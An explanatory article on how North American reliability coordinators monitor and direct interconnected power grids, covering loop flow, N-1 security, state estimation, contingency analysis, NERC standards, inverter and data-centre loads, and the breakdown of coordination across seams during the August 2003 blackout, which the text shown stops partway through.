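# Reliability coordinators and real-time authority across interconnected utilities, and whether networks of AI agents need an equivalent

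## Why interconnected utilities have a coordinator above them

A reliability coordinator is the organisation with the highest real-time authority over the high-voltage electricity grid in one region of North America. Its operators monitor the whole region and the neighbouring grids that affect it. They can order a utility to change a generator's output, switch a line on or off or, as a last resort, cut off power to some of its customers.

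Reliability coordinators exist because many separate companies share each grid, and a disturbance at one company reaches the others. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), counted nearly 3,500 utility organisations in North America but only three separate power grids. Each grid is called an interconnection, and its utilities' alternating-current systems run in step at about 60 cycles per second. The Eastern Interconnection covers roughly the eastern two thirds of the continental United States and Canada, the Western Interconnection covers most of the rest, and a third grid serves most of Texas. Only a few small direct-current ties link the three.

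### Power ignores company boundaries

The grid itself stores almost no electricity, so generators must produce power at the instant customers use it. That power spreads over every available path from generators to customers, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), so operators generally can't send it down a chosen line. Devices that steer alternating current exist, but the task force judged them too expensive for general use.

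Suppose utilities A and B each own one line between the same two cities, no other path exists, and B's line has three times the impedance of A's. A sends 400 megawatts (MW) from one city to a customer in the other. A's line carries 300 MW and B's carries 100 MW, although B has no part in the sale. Engineers call this loop flow. If a storm then brings down A's line, all 400 MW moves to B's line almost instantly. If that line can safely carry only 250 MW, B now has a serious overload that it did nothing to cause.

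Something like this happened on September 8, 2011, when the Southwest lost a 500-kilovolt line on the corridor that brings power from Arizona to San Diego. According to the federal inquiry's report, reproduced by PDHonline, power flows "instantaneously redistributed" and overloaded equipment on lower-voltage systems to the north. The same line had tripped two months earlier without causing cascading outages. But September 8 was hot, demand was near its peak, and generators around San Diego and in Mexico were running below their peak output. The harm from losing a line depends on conditions across the other utilities' grids at the time.

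A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags. If it sags close enough to a tree, current arcs across the gap and automatic protection switches the line off. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines, which heat up in turn and may fail too. This chain of failures is called a cascade. It can also spread when voltage sinks until it collapses, or when generators fall out of step with one another, after which the grid may break into electrical islands with too much or too little generation for their own customers. Operators usually have some minutes to respond to an overheated line, but instability can develop within a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second.

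### The N-1 criterion and the 30-minute rule

Lines and generators inevitably fail, and the American Antitrust Institute (2018) notes that this happens on the grid every day. Operators call the unexpected loss of one element a contingency. Their central rule, the N-1 criterion, requires that the grid be able to survive the worst single contingency at every moment. This means that after the loss, the remaining equipment generally stays within its emergency ratings, which are somewhat higher than its normal ratings, and the grid stays within its voltage and stability limits.

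For utilities A and B, the rule caps the sale at 250 MW because B's line might have to carry all of it alone. With both lines in service, A's carries 187.5 MW and B's carries 62.5 MW. Both could carry more, so a power trader could reasonably ask why the cap is not higher. A bigger problem is that A's operator cannot work out the cap from A's own equipment, because it depends on the rating of B's line.

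After a contingency, operators have to redo the calculation, because the grid has one element fewer, some other loss is now the worst one, and flows that were safe a minute ago may no longer be. At the time of the 2003 blackout, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC, now a Corporation), which sets the grid's operating rules, required operators to bring the grid back inside its normal limits, and into a condition where it could withstand the next worst loss, as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most. Operators do this mainly by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. If everything else fails, they disconnect customers, which the industry calls load shedding. NERC later made 30 minutes the longest permissible violation of the most dangerous class of operating limits, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the United States energy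 regulator, recorded in *Monitoring System Conditions* (2013).

The grid may not be prepared for a second loss within the 30 minutes. In a few places, operators guard against this by running the grid to survive two simultaneous losses (N-2), for instance around a dense city, or where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could disable both. Elsewhere they accept the risk. The task force warned that several losses in one area are probably related, which makes accepting the risk less safe than it would be if failures were independent. The rule also depends on operators knowing which elements are currently in service, and the measurements and software that tell them can fail.

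### Protection in seconds, minutes and years

Only automatic equipment can act in the first seconds of a disturbance. Relays disconnect a line or a generator before it is damaged. When demand exceeds generation and the frequency drops too far, other relays disconnect whole blocks of customers. The Western Interstate Energy Board's *Anticipating and Preparing for Multiple Reliability Coordinators in the Western Interconnection* counts more than 250 remedial action schemes in the western grid, which automatically detect conditions engineers foresaw and then trip generators, shed load or reconfigure lines. None of this equipment can deal with a situation outside its settings. When a relay disconnects a line to protect it, that line's power shifts onto neighbouring lines, so automatic protection helps spread cascades as well as stop them.

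The 30-minute rule is meant for human operators, who need minutes to read alarms, telephone other control rooms, redirect generators and decide whether to shed load. In the blackout of August 2003, operators had about an hour to act between the loss of a first major Ohio line and the start of the uncontrolled cascade. But once lines began to trip in Michigan, the Northeast separated from the rest of its interconnection within about ten seconds.

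Investigation and punishment take months to years. The 2011 outage in the Southwest unfolded in 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power. In 2015, FERC approved a $16 million settlement with the organisation that was the western coordinator at the time of the outage, with $13 million of the penalty offset by spending on staff, tools and other improvements. Investigations are still useful because NERC draws on past blackouts when it writes its standards, but the Western Interstate Energy Board found that only a few of the measures adopted after 2011 had been incorporated into new or revised standards or better tools.

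The reliability coordinator works alongside human operators and acts over minutes, too slowly to stop a cascade that crosses several states in ten seconds. It can keep the grid out of conditions in which a single loss could start such a cascade, and bring the grid back when it has drifted into them.

### Who does what

Until the mid-2000s, the grid's basic operating unit was the control area, usually one utility's territory. Its operator balanced generation against demand and ran the lines. North America had about 140 control areas in 2004. NERC has since given the two jobs separate names. A balancing authority keeps generation equal to demand in its area minute by minute. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in its area and can switch them or disconnect demand. One company may well hold both titles.

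The reliability coordinator stands above both. FERC described coordinators as the entities with the highest level of authority for reliable operation and with a wide-area view, which covers their whole area and the neighbouring areas that affect it. PS-Wiki's *Reliability Coordinator Area* (2025) reproduces the NERC definition, under which a coordinator's area includes one or more complete balancing areas. The coordinator leaves the daily work inside those areas to their operators. In 2004 the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force still placed the primary responsibility for reliability on the control areas, and gave coordinators the tasks of assessing the region's condition and coordinating emergency operations in real time.

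NERC already obliged every control area to meet the N-1 criterion and to warn its neighbours whenever a single contingency could threaten the interconnection, but an operator can only warn of a danger it recognises. In the case of A and B, neither side can see the danger, because A does not know the rating of B's line and B does not know what A is about to sell. Control areas could exchange all such data, and some exchange a lot of it, but somebody would still have to decide within half an hour whose generator reduces its output and who bears the cost. A coordinator that sees both sides and can give orders to either can make that decision in time. However, the coordinator can make mistakes of its own, and there is a new boundary to manage wherever one coordinator's area meets another's.

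A market operator runs the auctions where generators sell their power, and looks for the cheapest way to meet demand. The reliability coordinator decides which flows the grid can bear. The same organisation often does both jobs, though a coordinator may not trade in a market it runs. In much of the United States, that organisation is an independent system operator or regional transmission organisation, which directs the use of lines it does not own. FERC encouraged this arrangement. Its Order No. 2000, of December 1999, required a regional transmission organisation to be the "security coordinator" (the older name for the role) for all the lines it controlled, as FindLaw's *Rules Spurring Formation of Regional Transmission Organizations* explains. In Texas, ERCOT is both the sole balancing authority and the reliability coordinator for an entire interconnection, according to Texas RE, the regional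 body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards there.

NERC writes the reliability standards and enforces them. FERC reviews and approves those standards for the United States and oversees the enforcement.

### How the role came about

On November 9, 1965, a blackout in the Northeast cut off power to 30 million people, some of them for 13 hours, according to the slides *Impacts and Actions Resulting from the August 14, 2003 Blackout*. The blackout led to the creation of NERC in 1968, a voluntary body that relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and self-interest to get its rules followed. Some utilities had gone further well before that. PJM, now the coordinator for much of the Mid-Atlantic region, began as a power pool in 1935. But for most of the twentieth century, no higher body had real-time authority over a control area.

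Two large outages hit the western grid in the summer of 1996. The one on August 10 affected 7.5 million customers, according to the same slides. On January 6, 1997, NERC's board voted unanimously to require its regional councils to comply with all its reliability policies, where it had previously asked only for their best efforts. The board said peer pressure would not be sufficient, in a statement quoted by Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997). The West got its first coordinators in the late 1990s, when the industry called the work "security coordination". The order of events makes the 1996 outages a likely cause but doesn't prove it, and there was another reason in the same years.

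That reason was trade. In 1996 FERC ordered utilities to open their lines to competitors. Eight active power marketers sold 1.8 million megawatt-hours in the first quarter of 1995, and by the first quarter of 1999 more than 100 were selling over 400 million. FERC reported these figures in Order No. 2000 but cautioned that much of this was the same power being resold. The power from each physical sale spread over lines whose owners had no part in the sale, as in the case of A and B. When trades overloaded a line, operators could invoke a procedure to curtail them, and they did so over 300 times in 1998 and over 400 times in the first ten months of 1999. NERC wrote of power moving "in unprecedented amounts and in unexpected directions", but thought the existing procedures were adequate for the time being. A task force advising the Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that operators could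 run the grid more reliably if they coordinated over large areas.

In 1999 FERC counted 23 security coordinator areas. After the attacks of September 2001, according to the American Antitrust Institute, NERC used "security" only for the protection of the grid and otherwise said "operating reliability". This is presumably why the coordinators are now called reliability coordinators. There were 18 of them around the time of the 2003 blackout, and the rules they worked under still did not have the force of law in the United States. Congress later provided for legally binding rules, and in March 2007 FERC approved the first 83 mandatory standards.

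The most recent list, NERC's *Reliability Coordinators* (2022), dates from July 2022 and has 17 entries. All are ordinary coordinators except Alberta's system operator, which does the job for itself under provincial law.

| Kind of organisation | Reliability coordinators, July 2022 |
|---|---|
| System and market operators | Alberta Electric System Operator; California Independent System Operator; Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT); Independent Electricity System Operator (Ontario); ISO New England; Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO); New York Independent System Operator; PJM Interconnection; Southwest Power Pool |
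| Utilities and utility groups | British Columbia Hydro; Florida Reliability Coordinating Council; Hydro-Québec TransÉnergie; New Brunswick Power; Saskatchewan Power; Southern Company Services; Tennessee Valley Authority; VACAR-South |

The position of a reliability coordinator differs greatly between regions. In the task force's 2004 table, New York's coordinator oversaw one control area, which it ran itself, while MISO, the coordinator for much of the Midwest, oversaw 37. An instruction in New York therefore stayed within one organisation, but in the Midwest it usually had to go from one company to another.

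## The wide-area view: how a coordinator knows the state of the grid

A reliability coordinator often owns none of the lines it oversees, so nearly everything its operators know about the grid comes from sensors in other companies' substations. Those sensors measure only present conditions, but the N-1 criterion concerns what would happen if part of the grid failed. Coordinators therefore use software that estimates the grid's current state from the measurements and then simulates possible failures one at a time.

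An invented example shows why the simulation matters. Three parallel lines, each with a different owner, carry 1,200 MW into a city.

| Line | Flow now (MW) | Emergency rating (MW) | Share of rating in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 900 | 67% |
| B | 360 | 660 | 55% |
| C | 240 | 600 | 40% |

Each owner sees a line loaded well below its rating. But if A fails, B will have to carry 720 MW, which is 60 MW above its emergency rating. No owner can predict this overload from its own meters, because the flows, impedances and ratings needed to calculate it come from three different companies.

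### From the substation to the control room

Instruments in a substation measure the voltage there and the power on each line. Each circuit breaker, a switch that connects or disconnects equipment, signals whether it is open or closed. The owner's control centre collects this data through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), typically every few seconds, and forwards it to the coordinator's control centre at a similar pace.

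NERC's monitoring standard, *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-002-7), requires each coordinator to have redundant data equipment with separate routes, so that the failure of one router or power supply does not stop the flow of data between control centres. The coordinator must test the redundancy at least every 90 days and start repairs within two hours if the test fails. The requirement covers only equipment inside the coordinator's primary control centre. The backup does not have to take over automatically, and the coordinator does not need a further backup while one of the two paths is down for maintenance.

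To interpret the readings, the coordinator also keeps a network model, a database of every line, transformer and generator it considers relevant, with their impedances and ratings and the position of every breaker. Software combines the model with the latest breaker signals to work out which elements are currently connected to which. The points where they meet are called buses. A wrong breaker signal can do more harm than a wrong meter reading, because the software uses these connections to interpret all the other readings.

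### The state estimator

The readings never quite agree. Every meter has some error, the values arrive a few seconds apart, and a few are always missing. A program called the state estimator looks for the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings.

That condition, the "state", is the size and angle of the voltage at each bus. The angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. On a high-voltage line, the power flow is roughly proportional to the difference in angle between the two ends, divided by the line's impedance. The program can therefore use the voltages and angles to calculate the flow on every line in the model, including lines without a working meter.

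The usual method is weighted least squares. The program searches for the state x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

- x is the list of unknown voltages and angles. A grid with n buses has 2n − 1 unknowns, because the angle at the reference bus is zero by definition.
- zᵢ is the i-th measurement, and Σᵢ means that the program adds up the terms for all measurements.
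- hᵢ(x) is the value that a perfect meter in the same place would show if the grid were in state x. The program calculates it from the network model.
- σᵢ is the standard deviation of that meter's error, in other words its typical size. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more influence than poor ones.

Suppose line B has a meter at each end. One reads 356 MW with a typical error of 3 MW, and the other reads 366 MW with a typical error of 6 MW. The first meter's error is half as large, so its reading gets four times the weight. If we ignore all other measurements and the small power loss along the line, the best estimate is (4 × 356 + 366) / 5 = 358 MW.

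There is no such shortcut with thousands of buses. The functions hᵢ are not linear, so the program starts from a guess (often its previous solution) and corrects it repeatedly until the corrections become negligible, when engineers say the estimator has converged. Sometimes it does not converge, and the operators get no estimate.

The method also catches broken meters, provided there are more measurements than unknowns. Suppose B's only meter fails and shows 260 MW instead of 360. B's owner sees a line at 39% of its rating. But the city is drawing 1,200 MW while the three line readings add up to only 1,100, and the impedances in the model imply that B carries three fifths as much as A. No state fits all of this. The best fit leaves a large gap between B's meter reading and its calculated value, so the program can discard that reading and solve again. With exactly as many measurements as unknowns,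 some state would normally match every reading, and the program couldn't detect the error.

### Real-time contingency analysis

The estimate becomes the starting point for real-time contingency analysis, which removes one element at a time from the model and recalculates the flows. For the loss of line A, a good approximation of the new flow on B is:

flow on B after the loss = flow on B now + d × flow on A now

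Here d is the fraction of A's power that shifts to B. It depends on the impedances and on which other lines are in service. In the example d is 0.6, so B ends up with 360 + 0.6 × 600 = 720 MW. The remaining 40% of A's power moves to C. The full analysis looks like this:

| Line lost | Flow on A (MW) | Flow on B (MW) | Flow on C (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 720 | 480 | B exceeds its rating of 660 |
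| B | 857 | none | 343 | Within ratings |
| C | 750 | 450 | none | Within ratings |

Only the loss of A is a problem. It would endanger line B, which is loaded to little more than half of its rating. Operators who looked for trouble on the most heavily loaded line would have checked A instead of B.

After the loss of A, B carries 60% of the city's imports, so imports have to fall to 1,100 MW (0.6 × 1,100 = 660). Operators can achieve this by raising the output of power plants inside the city by 100 MW or, if no plants are available, by cutting demand by 100 MW. Either way, B's flow drops only from 360 to 330 MW, which its owner might hardly notice. If operators cut demand, customers lose power to prevent an overload that might never have happened. That is hard to order on the basis of a simulation, so operators need to trust the estimate behind it.

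Real coordinators run hundreds or thousands of such cases every few minutes, and the software alerts them to those that would break a limit. The analysis has two weaknesses. It covers only the contingencies that engineers have listed, and its standard form calculates only where flows and voltages settle after a loss. Engineers need separate, slower studies to calculate how flows and voltages swing in the first seconds.

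### What the rules require the coordinator to watch

NERC's first standard on the subject, IRO-003, was a single page. *Reliability Coordination* (2005) said that the coordinator "must have a wide area view" of its own area and its neighbours'. The coordinator had to monitor whatever it needed in all of these areas to detect potential limit violations in its own at any time, "regardless of prior planned or unplanned events". The standard listed no measures for auditing compliance.

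IRO-003 is no longer in force. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2015) asked FERC to retire it and 18 other standards and to approve nine consolidated ones in their place. In November 2015, FERC approved that filing's new version of IRO-002, which now contains the duty to look across the border.

Under IRO-002-7, the coordinator must monitor the grid's main facilities, the status of automatic remedial action schemes, and any lower-voltage equipment it has identified as necessary. It monitors these in its own area and in neighbouring coordinators' areas to find violations of system operating limits and interconnection reliability operating limits. System operating limits are the limits on flow or voltage within which operators must run the grid. Interconnection reliability operating limits are those whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled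 separation or cascading outages.

Transmission operators also have to watch limits in their own areas, so the coordinator repeats some of their work. FERC, quoted in a note to the standard, explains that an ordinary limit can become one of the dangerous ones as conditions deteriorate, and that the coordinator's monitoring provides a "necessary backup function".

A coordinator monitors its neighbours mainly to protect its own area. If line C ran through another coordinator's area, the first coordinator would have to monitor C because losing it would push more power onto A and B. IRO-002-7 does not make the first coordinator responsible for finding the problems of C's owner. In the West, where several coordinators share one interconnection, NERC also requires them to agree on a common method for deciding which elements to model and monitor, inside and outside their own areas, and which contingencies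 to simulate. They must derive their models from one reference model of the whole interconnection.

The monitoring systems must also give particular emphasis to alarms. The operators on duty must have the authority to approve planned maintenance on their own monitoring, analysis and communication tools, so an IT department can't take the state estimator down when demand is high without asking them.

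### The right to demand data

The coordinator depends on utilities for data, and IRO-010 requires them to send it. The coordinator writes a specification of the data it needs to plan the next day's operation, monitor the grid in real time and assess the consequences of possible failures. Companies that receive the specification must satisfy it, and NERC can penalise them if they don't. This means the coordinator does not have to negotiate with each utility or justify each reading it requests.

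The version now in force is IRO-010-5, which *Category 2 IBR Registration Initiative Update*, from MRO, one of the regional compliance bodies, lists as active and enforceable. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), published in February, approved its successor, IRO-010-6, which requires the coordinator's specification to also address data about solar plants, batteries and similar equipment. It also requires the models that companies supply for daily operation to be consistent with those they supply for long-term planning. NERC's draft *Implementation Plan* (2025) gave companies 36 months from FERC's approval to start reporting the new data, and IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026), the schedule of Ontario's system operator, gives an enforcement date of April 1, 2029.

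Many companies are involved. In its paperwork estimate for the new version, FERC counts 1,834 generator owners, 1,333 generator operators, 341 transmission owners, 299 distribution providers, 170 transmission operators and 97 balancing authorities, though many companies will be counted in more than one category. All are on NERC's compliance registry. A company not on the registry has no duty under IRO-010, however much its equipment affects the grid.

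### When the data arrive and the view is still wrong

Suppose line C is out of service for repairs, but a faulty signal shows its breakers as closed. In reality, A now carries 750 MW and B carries 450 MW. What the coordinator's operators see depends on how many other meters are working.

If all three lines have meters, the readings of 750, 450 and 0 MW contradict a model in which C is connected and should be carrying a fifth of the power. The estimator may fail to converge, which also stops the contingency analysis, as happened at the Midwest's coordinator on the day of the 2003 blackout. Or it may discard the correct readings as bad data, because it treats the model as correct.

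The situation is worse if the only working meter is the one for the city's total demand, because no reading then contradicts the false signal. The estimator converges on the same 600, 360 and 240 MW as before, and the contingency analysis predicts that B would carry 720 MW after the loss of A. The operators cut 100 MW and believe that the city is secure. If A now fails, B is the only line left and has to carry 1,100 MW. Every display looks normal until then, whereas a failed estimator would leave a gap on the screen that an alert operator could notice.

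An element missing from the model causes similar problems. Power still flows through it, so the calculated flows on nearby lines are slightly wrong, and the contingency analysis cannot show that the missing element would overload. Before the 2011 outage, operators in the Southwest had left relevant lower-voltage equipment out of their analysis. IRO-002-7 now covers such equipment, but only where the coordinator has identified it as necessary, which requires the coordinator to already suspect that it matters.

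The main defence against model errors is to compare models with the grid's actual behaviour. The order of February 2026 also approved a standard requiring planners to do this at least once every 24 months, using records supplied by coordinators and transmission operators. The check applies to planning models, but the new consistency rule in IRO-010-6 should eventually bring some of the benefit to the models used in control rooms. Even so, two years is a long time for an error to remain in a model that operators use every few minutes.

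### Small generators

Solar plants, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Most inverters track the grid's voltage and react to changes within milliseconds. FERC, drawing on a dozen NERC reports, noted that some inverters cut their output or disconnect when voltage or frequency varies, just when the grid most needs their power.

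State estimation cannot reveal this in advance. Suppose rooftop solar panels in the example city produce 200 MW, so that its customers use 1,400 MW while the lines still bring in 1,200. The estimator calculates the flows on A, B and C correctly. But the short circuit that takes A out of service also briefly lowers the voltage. If all the panels disconnect in response, B and C must carry the full 1,400 MW, and B's share is 840 MW instead of the 720 in the simulation. The planned cut of 100 MW would no longer be enough.

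The rules recently began to cover medium-sized plants. NERC created a category for inverter-based plants that fall outside its definition of the main grid but have a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC estimates that this adds 491 owners and 310 operators to its registry. Their registration took effect on May 15, 2026, according to the *FAQ* from WECC, the western compliance body. FERC (2026) confirmed in a filing on the existing IRO-010-5 that these owners and operators now have to satisfy the coordinator's data specification.

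Smaller installations, such as rooftop panels, have no such duty of their own. FERC wants the local distribution company to supply a combined model of them if their total effect on the grid is material, and otherwise they stay outside the mandatory standards. This seems reasonable, since no coordinator could use live data from every roof. But somebody has to judge when a growing number of panels has become material, and until then they appear in the simulation only as lower demand.

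Even for large plants, the models have gaps. Part of the 2026 package excuses owners of some older equipment from supplying detailed models of how it behaves in the first instants of a disturbance, if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six system operators, all of them coordinators, objected. They argued that the exemption pushes the work onto planners, who have neither the knowledge nor access to the equipment, and that planners could not accurately assess grids with many inverters without these models. NERC replied that owners would have to build the models by deliberately stressing their plants, which is itself a risk to the grid, that planners could use generic models instead, and that the number of exempt plants would shrink. FERC sided with NERC. The dispute concerns planning studies, but operators rely on studies of this kind for the fast behaviour that standard contingency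 analysis leaves out.

### Large computing loads

Data centres present the opposite problem, because their demand can suddenly disappear. On July 22, 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, many data centres switched from the grid to their backup supplies. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* puts the drop at roughly 3,000 MW and reports a rapid rise in frequency across the Eastern Interconnection. Existing control systems brought the grid back to normal, though it took longer than usual.

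The data centres' own protection settings determined when they disconnected, without an order from any grid company. A contingency analysis that simulates the loss of the line but leaves demand unchanged will miss this effect. If 500 MW of the example city's demand came from data centres that switch to backup when A fails, imports would fall to 700 MW and B would carry only 420 MW, so the predicted overload would not occur. But the interconnection would suddenly have 500 MW too much generation. If the data centres returned to the grid while A was still out, the flow on B would jump to 720 MW and overload the line.

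NERC has asked the industry to find out how these facilities behave. In May 2026 it issued its most serious type of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after responses to an earlier alert showed that companies generally lacked adequate processes for dealing with the risks from such loads. The list of data that planners should collect gives a good idea of what they have been missing:

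- the settings of backup power supplies, and the voltage and frequency at which equipment disconnects
- the voltage and timing at which the facility would reconnect
- how fast its consumption can rise or fall
- how much of the demand comes from computers and how much from cooling
- what the facility does, for instance AI training, ordinary data storage or cryptocurrency mining

Under the alert, planners should also look for cases where many such facilities could disconnect at the same time and add those cases to their lists of contingencies. Transmission owners should install fault recorders at the facilities. Coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities should set up direct lines of communication with the facilities, partly to keep themselves better informed.

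More data would not necessarily give operators time to respond. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes large drops in demand and strong oscillations that develop within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The fault recorders will mostly help investigators after such events. The wide-area view helps with events this fast only if engineers have already modelled the behaviour and operators run the grid with enough margin to survive it.

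For now, much of this is voluntary. Companies had to report their progress by August 3, 2026, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the recommended actions. The alert went to grid companies, not to the data centres, which hold the information. The American Public Power Association quotes NERC acknowledging that existing standards "were not designed to account for their unique characteristics". In April 2026, NERC posted draft criteria that would put data centres on its registry as "computational load entities" if they draw 20 MW or more, connect at 60 kilovolts or above and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment. It also posted a request to develop a standard for them.

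## Seams between coordinators: the blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, the coordinator for northern Ohio lacked information that a neighbouring coordinator could have supplied in one telephone call. This, along with several failures inside one Ohio utility, let a local problem grow into a blackout across eight states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that the blackout interrupted 61,800 MW of demand in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

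The blackout happened on an ordinary hot day. FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines failed first, reached a peak demand of 12,165 MW in its Ohio control area, well below its record of 13,299 MW. In the task force's simulations, the grid at 15:05 Eastern time could still have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies. The uncontrolled cascade began an hour later, and during that hour operators at four organisations each had information that the others needed.

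### Four kinds of seam

The industry calls the boundary between two operating organisations a seam. Power crosses it freely, but some of what operators need to manage that power may not. At least four things can go wrong there:

- In a data seam, readings or breaker signals from one side do not reach the other side's software.
- In a model seam, both sides have data but represent the same grid differently, for instance with different ratings for one line.
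- In a procedure seam, operators may see a problem but have not agreed who calls whom and what happens next.
- In an authority seam, the organisation that sees the need for action cannot order it on the other side.

Northern Ohio had all four kinds of problem, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A faster data link helps little if the coordinators at either end disagree about how much a line can carry. Two coordinators with identical screens can still lose half an hour if neither knows whose job it is to act.

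### Who was responsible for northern Ohio

FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio, which includes Cleveland and Akron, with MISO as its coordinator. Directly to the south, American Electric Power (AEP) ran its own control area under a different coordinator, PJM. High-voltage lines crossed between the two areas, and each company owned part of at least one of them. The boundary between coordinators also divided FirstEnergy's corporate group, with four of its seven utilities forming the Ohio control area under MISO and the other three under PJM.

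The task force counted 18 interfaces where a control area under MISO met one under PJM. PJM ran its original territory as a single control area, but AEP and several other western companies, which it supervised from a separate desk, remained control areas of their own.

Before approving the arrangement, FERC asked NERC for a formal assessment of whether the two coordinators' plans could maintain reliability. NERC provisionally concluded that they could. It audited the plans in November and December 2002, and some of the auditors' recommendations were still open when the task force reported in 2004.

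### MISO's state estimator fails

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator, the program that reconstructs flows and voltages from imperfect measurements, produced a result with too large an error. A 230-kilovolt line in Indiana had gone out of service, but MISO had not yet linked that line's status to the program. This first failure did not involve PJM. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a contingency analysis by 13:07. While looking for the error, however, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

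MISO discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator then failed for another reason. At 14:02 the 345-kilovolt Stuart-Atlanta line had touched a tree and tripped (switched off automatically). The line belonged to the control area of Dayton Power and Light in southern Ohio, so PJM was the coordinator that monitored it. Its loss had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's grid but changed flows inside MISO's area. MISO's model still had the line in service, so the measured flows did not match the model.

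MISO checked NERC's outage-reporting database and found nothing. Dayton had not immediately posted the outage, and no rule set a deadline for doing so. At 15:09 an engineer told a MISO operator that Stuart-Atlanta seemed to be the problem. The operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service, and the engineer spent another twenty minutes trying to get a solution on that assumption. Around 15:30 the operator phoned PJM, which confirmed that the line was out.

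After that, the contingency analysis worked at 15:41, and both programs were running automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The task force considered them effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, despite the analyst's successful manual run at about 13:00.

The data seam explains only part of this outage. MISO still regarded the estimator as under development, and for an hour and a half after the manual run nobody noticed that it was off. But from 14:40 until about 15:30, the estimator lacked only the status of one line, which PJM had.

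### FirstEnergy's alarms fail

Separately, the program that produced FirstEnergy's alarms froze shortly after 14:14. Operators can't watch thousands of values at once, so they rely on alarms to point out changes. FirstEnergy's operators did not know the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that nothing had happened.

The main computer running the alarm program failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main machine by 15:08. The restart did not bring the alarms back, and the staff did not ask the control room whether they were working. The control room first told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42. FirstEnergy's control room also lacked the large wall map of major lines and plants that many control rooms have.

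For most of the afternoon, the rest of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP, while FirstEnergy's own operators did not know what was happening on their grid.

Receiving the data, however, did not ensure that MISO's operators would notice an outage. When FirstEnergy's first major line tripped at 15:05, MISO's computers registered the change in its circuit breakers, but the display did not show which line the breakers belonged to. MISO had not built the part of its model that would have identified the lost line from its open breakers, so operators had to look it up separately. They missed the signals and discovered the loss only that evening, when they went through the log.

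### Four lines in an hour

| Time | 345-kilovolt line lost | Loading when it tripped | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% of its rating | Neither FirstEnergy's nor MISO's operators recognised it at the time |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% of its rating | MISO saw a resulting overload and phoned FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% of its emergency rating | AEP, which owned one end, phoned FirstEnergy at 15:45 |
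| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Above 120% of its rating | The cascade began |

The Harding-Chamberlin, Hanna-Juniper and Star-South Canton lines all failed after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. None was above its emergency rating, so an operator who looked only for severe overloads would not have expected them to fail. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 15:39 lines in the weaker 138-kilovolt network underneath began to fail too. Sixteen eventually did, which cut off about 600 MW of demand in and around Akron.

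Protective relays disconnected the Sammis-Star line even though it had not touched a tree, because they measured a high current at a low voltage, which looks like a short circuit. This cut the 345-kilovolt path from eastern to northern Ohio, and the power moved onto lines in neighbouring areas that could not carry it.

After losing the Harding-Chamberlin line, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under NERC's rules to make the grid secure again. Hanna-Juniper failed after 26 minutes, and Star-South Canton followed less than ten minutes later. The rule depends on failures being rare enough for operators to recover between them, and they were not that rare on lines above untrimmed trees.

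### Phone calls between people who doubted each other

At 14:27, more than an hour before its final failure, the Star-South Canton line touched a tree, tripped and reconnected automatically. AEP saw this at its end of the line and phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32. FirstEnergy's alarms were broken, and its operator said he had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19, now with confirmation from the substation, and got the same answer. A minute later, persuaded by FirstEnergy's answers, AEP's staff decided to treat their own correct recording as a "fluke".

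From 15:35, FirstEnergy's own people began to call the control room. Power plants reported voltage spikes, and another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened. The operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times, the last time to warn that his unit was close to tripping. One control room operator still thought the cause must be in the local distribution network or "somebody else's problem". At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported that it had seen a line touch a tree, but it named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on the line the crew named, which added to the confusion.

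MISO's call at 15:36 was about what would happen to another line if FirstEnergy lost Hanna-Juniper. When the call began, MISO's operator did not know that Hanna-Juniper had tripped four minutes earlier.

At 15:48 PJM called MISO about the loss of Star-South Canton. The two coordinators found that their figures for the flow on Sammis-Star did not match, and began to wonder whether Star-South Canton had come back into service. At 15:56 PJM phoned FirstEnergy directly and said that Sammis-Star appeared to be above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this. Its operators knew by then that they had lost lines of their own, but they still looked elsewhere for the origin of the trouble ("AEP must have lost some major stuff").

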